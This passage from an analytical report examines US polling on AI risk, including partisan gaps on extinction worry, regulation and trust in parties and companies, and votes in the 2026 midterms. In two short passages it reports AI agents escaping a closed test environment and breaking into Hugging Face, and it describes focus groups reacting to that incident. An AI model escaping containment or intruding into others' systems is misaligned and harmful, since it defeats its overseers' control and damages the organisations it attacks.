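to the party gap. To produce all 16 points in the ABC poll, *b* would have to be about 60. That would mean that 60% of the highly concerned saw a high risk of extinction and nobody else did, which is not believable. If *b* were 30, environmental worry would account for about 8 points, or half the gap. The 14-point growth in the environmental gap between 2025 and 2026 would then have added only about 4 points to the gap on extinction. Even these figures assume that environmental worry causes the fear of extinction.

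The influence could also run the other way, from distrust of AI to concern about its environmental harm. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment comparing opinion on data centres with opinion on landfills, warehouses and nuclear power plants. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data centre. If so, people who fear or distrust AI may look for reasons to oppose data centres, and environmental damage is a respectable reason. Concern about AI in 2025 was high compared with concern about meat and air travel, which also fits this explanation.

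A survey could test this explanation in the same way as the link between climate worry and AI worry, by asking the same people about AI's environmental impact and about AI catastrophe. If, within each party, people who worried more about one did not also worry more about the other, the explanation would fail.

A published breakdown can sometimes show that party alone doesn't explain a result, even without a separate analysis of each party. Gallup found that 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans opposed local data centres. If only party mattered, opposition in any other group of Americans would fall between 63% and 75%, because the group would be a mix of these three. Among people not worried about the environment it was 52%, so environmental worry probably made a difference within parties as well. In the ABC poll, Democrats were the party group most likely to see a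 high risk of extinction, at 40%. If the share were well over 40% among people highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, party alone could not explain it.

None of these pollsters appears to have published that breakdown. Several surveys come close:

- The ABC poll asked about extinction and data centres, but it put several questions to only half the sample. If those two went to different halves, nobody answered both. Opposition to a data centre is also only a rough measure of environmental worry.
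- AP-NORC's October poll asked about human control and environmental harm. Its respondents' answers could be compared within each party, though there would be few people in either party who thought human control unimportant.
- The 2025 AP-NORC/EPIC survey asked about climate change, AI's environmental impact and whether AI would hurt society, but not about catastrophe.
- The New York Times/Siena poll did not ask about AI safety at all, according to Infobae.

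Even a strong link within each party would not show which worry came first. Age could produce such a link, because young adults are especially concerned about AI's environmental impact and also worry more than older people about AI ending humanity. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show a random half of their respondents a news report about a data centre's water use, and then ask everyone how likely AI is to cause human extinction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect among Democrats, they would need about 350 Democrats in each half, or about 1,400 for a 5-point effect.

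## Regulation, trust in the parties and votes

Democrats and Republicans could disagree about how dangerous AI is but want the same laws, or worry equally but disagree about what the government should do. Klineberg's 1998 article found the second pattern among liberals and conservatives on the environment. Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, but the parties differ more on regulation than on the risk of human extinction.

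### Support for regulation

In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked a national sample whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed. They call this agreement between the parties, partly because party had no significant effect after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology.

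That finding is weaker than it sounds because the analysis includes ideology, so it in effect compares conservative Democrats with conservative Republicans. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so if liberals want regulation more than conservatives do, party may have no separate effect even though the parties differ. In a poll with about 400 people from each party, a 12-point gap would usually be larger than sampling error.

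A few months after the poll, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen and colleagues connect the vote with public opinion, but they had asked about government regulation in general, so support for strict regulation doesn't show that people want the states to do it. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 52% said the federal government should take the lead rather than individual states.

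Annenberg also found that two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes Democrats and Republicans as sharing this view "in roughly equal measure", but gives figures of 77% for Democrats and 53% for Republicans. The Pulse of NH reports about the same gap in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026.

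| Pollster and date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | +26 |
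| Pew, March 2026 | The federal government is doing too little about climate change | 87% | 31% | +56 |

Republican support for regulation was almost identical in the three AI polls, even though the share of Republicans who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI fell over this period. ScienceBlog reports that too little regulation was a complaint even of 43% of the most optimistic group, those who thought AI's effect on the country would be very positive.

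Democratic support was higher in 2026 than in 2025, but the questions had also changed. UMass asked what the government should do, while Annenberg and ABC asked people to judge what it had done so far. By then Trump had been president for over a year, and some Democrats who said "too little" were probably expressing their opinion of his administration. The same is true of Pew's climate question, so it is a fair comparison. The party gap on AI regulation is a little under half the gap on climate policy. Most Republicans want the government to do more about AI, but fewer than a third want it to do more about climate change.

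The parties differ much more on questions that name politicians. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on various issues, the parties were 65 points apart on AI, 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. In the ABC poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, as did half of non-MAGA Republicans and at most a fifth of MAGA Republicans, who make up about 6 in 10 of the party. Disapproval among all Republicans was therefore at most about 32%, and the party gap was at least 60 points. That gap is as wide as the one on climate worry, but most of it must come from opinions of Trump, since the same Republicans and Democrats were only 26 points apart on whether the government should regulate more.

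### Support when a policy has a cost

Almost everyone supports making AI safe if a survey question mentions no serious drawback. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

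When 86% of adults support the standards, support must be broad in both parties. If 48% of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, as in Pew's 2026 data, then at least 71% of Republicans supported the standards, even if all of the 14% of adults who did not were Republicans. The party gap could therefore not have been more than 29 points.

Quinnipiac did mention one drawback, slower development, but most Americans seem to see that as a benefit. In the same poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The question about standards gave these people no reason to object, since it did not mention higher prices, lost investment or the chance that Chinese companies would ignore the standards. It also left open who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that failed to meet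 them. A law has to settle those points, and people who agree about "safety standards" may disagree about any particular version.

AP-NORC's poll of 24–28 September 2026 asked people how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About 8 in 10 adults overall gave high importance to human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call both human control and innovation "extremely important" without considering whether the two conflict.

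The parties differed more on goals that could compete with safety. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans were more likely to rate growing the economy and competing with countries like China as highly important. They also seem to think the country has more to gain from AI. In the ABC poll, 41% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats saw a big chance that the growth of AI would lead to US dominance in the technology. Many Republicans would therefore see a greater downside in a proposal that might let China take the lead, even if they feared AI as much as Democrats did.

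In a Fox News poll from December 2025, majorities of both parties preferred careful development of AI to racing ahead of countries like China. This is better evidence of agreement between the parties than Quinnipiac's 86%, because voters had to give something up. But Fox asked the question before Trump's public campaign against slowing AI down in September 2026, so Republicans might answer differently now.

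An experiment would show more precisely how much the agreement depends on questions not mentioning drawbacks. A pollster could ask a random half of respondents whether they support safety standards, and the rest whether they would support them even if China might take the lead. If support fell by 10 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, the pollster would need up to about 780 people from each party in each half, or about 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

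### Confidence in the government and in AI companies

Pew Research Center has asked twice how much confidence people have in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
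|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The gap on government moved by 29 points in under two years, faster than the gap on general AI concern. Sampling error cannot explain a change this large. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on 5,119 adults, and if the 2024 survey was about as precise, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 4.5 points.

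The obvious explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Trump was in 2026, and people usually trust the government more when their own party runs it. The Washington Times (2026) cites a Pew survey from 2025, Trump's first year back in office, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI well. Pew's question was different, but the result suggests that the reversal came soon after the change of government.

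The same answer may also have meant different things in the two years. Republicans in 2024 might have lacked confidence because they expected Biden's officials to regulate too heavily, and Democrats in 2026 because they expected Trump's officials to do almost nothing. Democrats still want regulation despite their distrust. If 74% of them doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively and 80% say it is not regulating enough, at least 54% must hold both views, assuming that opinion did not change much between February and October. Under a Democratic president, the gap on confidence could well reverse again, and the gap on whether the government is doing enough would probably narrow.

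Each party's trust in companies changed less, but the change is harder to attribute to the president alone, since he does not run them. Republicans' distrust fell by 7 points and Democrats' rose by 6. As with Country B, these shifts offset each other, and the national figure was 59% in both years.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known companies, found a similar split. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also had better reputations among Republicans. Anthropic, which first appeared in the survey in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point.

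Anthropic's result suggests that people do not judge all AI companies alike. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute may have kept Anthropic from becoming associated with the Republican side. But the survey has no earlier score for the company, so its gap may already have been small before the dispute.

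Reputation scores don't measure worry about catastrophe. Someone can admire OpenAI's products and still think its technology could kill everyone, and many of the companies in the survey are known mainly for social media or computer chips. Distrust of the companies is also common in both parties. More than half of Republicans lacked confidence in them in 2026, and in September a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

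### Which party people trust on AI

Voters know roughly where each party stands on climate, but many trust neither party on AI. Four polls measured this trust in the weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. The New York Times/Siena figures come from *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), and the Quinnipiac figures come from *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

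| Poll (2026) | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Quinnipiac, published 29 September | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 26% | 19% | 49% neither |

The polls disagree about which party people trust more, and much of the difference in the levels of trust probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, and 13% did. With no obvious way to reject both parties, many people probably choose the one they usually vote for. In the two polls that found large numbers trusting neither party, only about 45% of adults preferred one party to the other.

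A Democratic lead on AI may also just reflect the party's general popularity at the time of the poll. Quinnipiac found voters favouring Democrats by 13 points on AI and by 12 points for control of the House of Representatives. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats did worse on AI than on any other issue it asked about. They trailed by 2 points on AI, which is within the margin of error, but led on all the others, including by 7 points on both the economy and immigration. Rothschild reports that Republicans were 15 points ahead on AI among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

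Even partisans are unsure which party would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle it, and about 3 in 10 of each chose neither, according to the Los Angeles Times. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% of voters had no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues. Earlier in the year, 24% of Annenberg's respondents said Harris and Trump would have done about the same job on AI, while only 7% said so about immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do."

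Democrats may have been gaining trust on AI. In the April 2026 ABC poll, Americans trusted the two parties about equally on the issue. By October Democrats led by 7 points, more than the margin of error of about 3 or 4 points, but about half of Americans still trusted neither party.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. In the CNN Voter Poll, run by the research firm SSRS, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote. Those voters chose Democratic House candidates by 66% to 31%.

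That is a much larger margin than Democrats won among voters as a whole. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) gives results for nearly 80,000 voters, apparently from the same survey. Weighting its figures for men and women by their share of the electorate puts the House vote at about 54% to 44% for Democrats. If the 23% of voters who called the issue crucial split 66% to 31%, the others must have split about 50% to 48%. These numbers imply that 28% of Democratic House voters called the issue crucial, which fits the figure of fewer than 3 in 10 in Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*.

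The lopsided vote does not mean that AI won anyone over. Counting leaners, Democrats were 48% of voters and Republicans 44%. Suppose that among the people who called AI and data centres crucial, 62% were Democrats, 30% Republicans and 8% independents, and that each group voted like everyone else in it. The result is

(0.62 × 97%) + (0.30 × 6%) + (0.08 × 55%) ≈ 66%

for Democratic candidates, exactly what the poll found. On these assumptions, about 30% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans called the issue crucial, a gap of 14 points, and nobody changed their vote because of it.

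Voters could also call several issues crucial. Scripps News reports that 62% of Democratic House voters called government corruption crucial, 59% said the same of the cost of living, and 98% disapproved of Trump's presidency. CBS News (2026) also found that people voting for Democrats were more likely than people voting for Republicans to call the cost of living crucial. Supporters of the party out of power were angrier about the state of the country and may have been more willing to call any problem crucial. Many of the voters who called data centres crucial would have voted Democratic for other reasons.

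Some evidence suggests that data centres mattered beyond party loyalty. The academic researchers who polled on data centres in August found that opponents of local ones favoured the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. According to their article in Talking Points Memo, opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. But they do not list disapproval of Trump among these factors. A Republican who disapproved of Trump might both dislike the data centres he was promoting and plan to vote against his party.

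CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In the ABC voter poll, 6% of Republicans voted Democratic. If 58% of Republican voters opposed a local data centre, as Republican adults did in October's ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, then at most about 1 in 10 of those opponents (6% out of 58%) voted Democratic.

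Ballot measures let people vote on the issue without voting against their party. Talking Points Memo reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centre construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. Measures also passed in strongly Republican Kansas and North Dakota, though the Kansas measure restricted a type of battery storage. These results fit the polls on regulation, in which Republicans often support restrictions on AI but do not treat them as a reason to vote for Democrats.

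None of these voting results isolates fear of an AI catastrophe. A voter could call data centres crucial because of noise, water use or electricity bills. Among Democratic House voters, 88% opposed a data centre in their community and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society, so at least a quarter of the opponents did not share that view. Presumably only some of those who did had human extinction in mind. To measure the effect of worry about catastrophe, a voter poll would have to ask about it directly and compare people of the same party who felt the same way about Trump.

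Climate is a far more partisan voting issue than AI. In George Mason University and Yale's November 2025 survey, about 60% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans called global warming very important to their vote, when the survey's four partisan groups are weighted by their shares of 2026 voters. If those climate voters had voted like the rest of their party, they would have backed Democratic House candidates by about 85% to 13%. This estimate is rough, because "very important" is a lower bar than "crucial" and the 2025 survey covered registered voters rather than people who voted. Still, nearly a third of the voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed a Republican, more than twice the estimated share among climate voters.

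## What might be driving the parties apart

Since 2023, liberal Democrats have become more worried about AI, while conservative Republicans have become less worried or stayed the same, depending on the survey question. Moderates in both parties have changed little. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern in who should have changed their views and when.

| Explanation | What the polls should show if it is the main cause |
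|---|---|
| People follow *political cues*, which are signals from party leaders or other trusted figures about what their side believes | Opinion moves after leaders take sides, mostly among partisans who follow politics closely |
| People worry less when their own party governs | The parties move in opposite directions soon after a change of president, and move back after the next one |
| Liberals and conservatives differ over business and regulation | The gap is widest on companies, inequality and laws, and some gap existed from the start |
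| The parties' membership changed | Party totals move although few individuals change their minds |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. The effects of cues from party leaders and of which party governs are especially hard to separate, because Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed both who governed and what the president said about AI.

### What politicians did, and when

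As late as 2024, AI did not feature prominently in either party's platform or social media posts. The new administration then took a clear position, which the Washington Times describes as deregulation, infrastructure and national competitiveness, along with a reversal of earlier federal oversight measures. For 2025, Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* cites the proposed 10-year limit on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from Trump's budget bill, and an AI Action Plan that could also restrict regulation. On 2 June 2026, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, Trump signed an executive order on AI developers that relied on voluntary action.

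Democratic strategists were looking for their own message on AI by early 2026. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises an AI survey by the firm Blue Rose Research. The survey's last slide is about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". But messages tested in March may not have reached many voters by June.

The most prominent clash began in early September 2026, when Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sides with the Democrats, proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence. The Blaze reports that Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. By the middle of the month he had rejected new guardrails on AI in general. He also dismissed concerns about AI's dangers as "a hoax".

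Not all of the September cues followed party lines. According to Common Dreams, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined a forum in Washington on 15 September called "The Pro-Human Assembly". The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes" on the most advanced AI. He said this should not be a partisan issue, but in the same message he accused technology investors of backing Trump in return for "a free hand on AI policy". Republicans who saw the message might well have remembered the accusation better than the appeal for unity.

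Pew Research Center (2026) finished its interviews on 28 June, before AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a closed test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 7-point gap that Pew found therefore cannot be explained by that incident or by the arguments of September, which could have affected only later polls, such as YouGov's in September and ABC's in October. If political cues caused the gap, most of them must have come from the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI, since Democratic warnings were not yet prominent.

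### Cues on climate

The best evidence that politicians can divide the public over a technical danger comes from climate change. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls to measure Americans' scepticism about climate science, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They then used software to analyse news coverage from the same period and tested which features of it were associated with changes in scepticism. They found an association with cues from politicians, and cues from Democrats mattered most, including for Republicans' views.

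Merkley and Stecula call these *out-group cues*, meaning signals from the other side. On this account, Republicans grew sceptical more because Democrats were warning about climate change than because their own leaders told them to. News coverage and opinion can move together for other reasons, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They interpret it as further evidence that the cues caused some of the scepticism. The participants were not a random sample of the public, but random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups within the sample.

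Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives who took in more political news were more sceptical about climate change, and news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts. News exposure made no difference to their views on evolution, so an ideological divide can exist without politicians sustaining it. A pollster could test whether politicians sustain the divide over AI by comparing Republicans who follow politics closely with those who don't. If cues from Trump lowered Republican worry, it should be lowest among those who pay most attention. If religious or other values matter more, attention should make little difference.

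Views about AI seem susceptible to this kind of influence. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people rely on mental shortcuts when a subject is too technical for them to judge. The paper is about climate science, but very few voters can judge whether an AI system might escape human control either.

The cues on AI, however, run in a different direction from those on climate, where Democrats raised the alarm and Republicans reacted against it. A Republican president promoted AI first, so Democrats should have been the ones to react against the other party. Pew's results fit this reasonably well. Republican concern had nearly stopped falling by June 2025, but Democratic concern rose by another 5 points over the following year, as the administration's support for AI became better known.

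If concern about AI follows the same pattern as concern about climate, Republicans should now become less worried as Sanders and other figures on the left warn about superintelligence. YouGov's September 2026 poll shows no sign of this yet, since conservatives were about as concerned about extinction as in 2023. But a few weeks of warnings may not be enough to change opinion, since the Republican shift on climate took a decade.

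Cues on the right are also mixed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with those of Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who wants AI developed quickly. It also found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. The institute argues for this kind of regulation, but its results do not conflict with other polls. In Politico's poll of 13–15 September, 44% of Trump's voters wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 40% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze. The sample included about 650 Trump voters, so the two positions were effectively tied, although Trump had taken a side on the question. Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

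Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no party difference. In their survey, 85.2% of Democrats, 84.2% of Republicans and 86.8% of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. These figures include people who saw AI as only somewhat risky, so they would hide any party difference in how serious the worry is. They do suggest that Trump's enthusiasm for AI has not convinced many Republicans that it is safe.

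### Whether people worry less when their party governs

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats when Joe Biden was president, but Democrats are more worried now under Trump. We would expect this switch if people trusted their own party to keep dangerous technology under control.

Trust in the government changed very quickly. In a March 2025 survey, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the US to regulate AI well (Pew Research Center, 2025). Trump had been back in office for about two months, too short a time for much to have happened on AI policy. The gap looks like a reaction more to who was president than to anything he had done about AI.

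General concern about AI moved more slowly, and lost confidence in the government can probably explain only part of the change. Suppose that people who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI are 20 points more likely than others to be mainly concerned about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the party gap on confidence moved by 29 points. This would shift the gap on concern by

0.29 × 20 ≈ 6 points

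out of the 16 points that it moved between August 2024 and June 2026. To explain all 16, doubters would have to be 55 points more likely to be concerned, which is hard to believe.

Republicans' views on jobs are also evidence against the idea that they feel safer about AI in general. Their pessimism about AI and employment fell by only 2 points between August 2024 and June 2026, even though their party took power in that period. People may trust a president to handle AI and still think employers will use it to replace workers.

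An older survey is a more serious problem for the idea that people become warier of AI whenever the other party governs. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe polled Americans in 2018, during Trump's first term, and found that Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, which is the opposite of what we would expect. Perhaps few people in 2018 connected AI with the government. In that case, control of the White House matters only once a president is identified with the technology, and the explanation becomes hard to distinguish from one based on cues.

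Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI "may be reassuring some Americans in his own party". In the Axios Harris Poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. But people are poor at remembering how their opinions have changed. Pew asked the same question in June 2025 and June 2026, and the share of Republicans who were mainly concerned fell by 1 point.

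Another possibility is that something such as the spread of chatbots was worrying the whole country, but Republicans resisted the trend. In Fox News' polling, worry rose between late 2023 and late 2025 by about as much among independents as among Democrats, but apparently by much less among Republicans. If the cause was national, the Democratic rise needs no partisan explanation, and either cues from Trump or confidence in his government could explain the smaller rise among Republicans. The poll had only about 140 independents, so the estimate of their rise is very imprecise.

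A Democratic presidency would provide a clearer test. If worry about AI depends on which party controls the government, it should fall among Democrats and rise among Republicans soon after the inauguration. If people have instead learned to see that worry as a left-wing position, Democrats should stay worried even when their own party is in power.

### Views on business and regulation

Conservatives usually trust private companies more than liberals do and want less regulation of them, so they might worry less about what AI companies build. In the ABC poll, the parties were much further apart on inequality and regulation than on extinction, which supports this explanation. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar result from a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. People's beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to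 follow existing political divides in North America, which suggests that politicians could easily exploit them.

A lasting difference in values cannot by itself explain why the gap between the parties changed direction. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about business long before 2023, yet Republicans were then the party more worried about AI.

In surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported regulating AI more strongly and consistently than Republicans did, although Republican officials moved notably towards majority support between the two years. Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters at the time, even though Republican officials were less keen to regulate it. The divide among officials was, if anything, narrowing shortly before the divide among the public began to reverse, so local politicians do not seem to have led their voters.

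Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found broad support for AI policy in both parties when they surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states. With so few replies, the margin of error on a party gap is about 17 points, so the survey could easily have missed a gap as large as the 2026 party gaps on extinction. The legislators who replied were also probably more interested in AI than most.

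Jacobson and her colleagues then studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan:

- how politicians define the problem
- which policy tools they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which existing area of policy the issue becomes attached to

Early sponsors of AI bills had some control over all four. They could present a bill as a matter of insurance pricing, for example, and avoid policing or racial justice, where the parties already had fixed positions. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping". Doing this became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger regulation. The case studies cover only bills that became law, not those that died in party fights, so they may make early cooperation look easier than it was.

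This could reconcile the ideological explanation with the timing. Liberals' and conservatives' values may have stayed the same but given them no reason to disagree about AI until it became a question of powerful companies, inequality and federal rules.

Eichen and colleagues had expected the parties to divide clearly over strict AI regulation because they differ on regulating business in general, but they regarded the 12-point gap in their April 2025 poll as agreement. In the same poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, a 7-point gap that could be due to chance.

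An AI Policy Institute poll published a few weeks after Trump's June 2026 order found the same 12-point gap on a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favour. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, also found that majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, but a year and a half of deregulation under Trump had evidently not turned most Republicans against them.

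### Changes in who belongs to each party

The gap could also have changed because different people now call themselves Democrats or Republicans. Party switching would have to be implausibly common to explain Pew's trend on its own. People could more easily have changed how they describe their ideology without leaving their party, but Pew's results for moderates make this explanation unlikely too.

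The simplest reading of Pew's results is that many liberals and conservatives changed their minds, not just their political labels. If many worried conservative Republicans had started calling themselves moderates, worry would have fallen among conservatives and risen among moderate and liberal Republicans. Pew found the fall but no significant rise. If worried moderate Democrats had started calling themselves liberals, worry should have fallen among the remaining moderates, but Pew found no significant change in that group. Sampling error or an opposite shift in opinion could still hide some relabelling.

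Age is a related explanation, because young adults lean Democratic. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that their excitement about AI has fallen as their worry has grown. Axios links the party shift partly to young people's fear of losing entry-level jobs. But its own poll suggests that age explains little of the party gap. The Washington Times gives the share who expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages:

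| Group | Expect harm |
|---|---|
| Generation Z | 42% |
| Millennials | 33% |
| Generation X | 39% |
| Baby boomers | 37% |
| Democrats | 40% |
| Republicans | 32% |

The 8-point gap between the parties in worry about jobs is mostly due to something other than age. The largest difference between generations is 9 points. Suppose the share of Democrats who belong to Generation Z were 20 points higher than the share of Republicans who do, and the share who are millennials were 20 points higher among Republicans. The parties probably differ much less in age than that, and the resulting gap would still be only 0.20 × 9, or about 2 points. Age could matter more for other worries.

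### Experiments with party labels

Only an experiment can show that politicians caused a shift in opinion, since polls can show only that the shift came after they spoke. It is hard to find a published experiment that attributes a warning about AI catastrophe to a party or a named politician and reports the effects on each party. The closest ones test something slightly different.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports a preregistered American experiment in which some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. It tested whether people discount such information when it concerns their own side. The researchers also asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In a group of 1,477 people who strongly preferred Republicans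 to Democrats, 41% said yes. This is close to the 44% of Trump's voters who wanted a pause in September 2026, so Republican support for stopping AI development does not seem to have collapsed, though the questions differ and reading about deception may have raised the earlier figure. The experiment varied the party of politicians who misused AI, not of politicians who warned about it.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which ChatGPT tried to talk participants out of a misconception. It was 28% less persuasive when they had first read that it was biased against their party. Party labels can therefore reduce people's trust in a particular AI system, but the study did not test whether they also affect how dangerous people think AI is.

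The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* took the opposite approach, showing people quotations about AI from well-known figures without saying who wrote them. Only 18% disagreed with one about the benefits of faster scientific progress, but people were much less willing to treat advancing AI as a moral duty. Anonymous quotations measure what people think of a claim when they have no cue to follow. To measure the effect of the cue, a researcher could show a second random group the same quotations with the names attached. With about 390 Republicans in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect among Republicans.

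### The Engagious message tests

The most detailed evidence on how liberals and conservatives react to warnings about AI catastrophe comes from focus groups. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held rounds on 28 and 29 July 2026 and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used *dial tests*, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants. The script favoured safety rules, and the summary reads as advice to people who want them.

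In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Including Musk, who had backed Trump in 2024, was apparently not enough to win conservatives over, but the script named all three men together, so Engagious could not separate their effects. The conservatives' response is consistent with Jacobson and colleagues' earlier suggestion that technology executives can provoke a partisan reaction where academics would not.

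For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives in its script with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The new script worked with both liberals and conservatives, and participants who might have dismissed a future catastrophe as scaremongering found it plausible. They brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

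The break-in may not explain all of the improvement. Engagious also changed the script to admit that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially among liberals. News about AI also changed between the rounds. To measure how much the Hugging Face story added, Engagious would have had to present the old script to a random half of the August participants. Focus groups are also too small to show how common a reaction is in the public. They are better for learning why people react as they do, and the conservatives in these groups seem to have doubted the messengers more than the danger.

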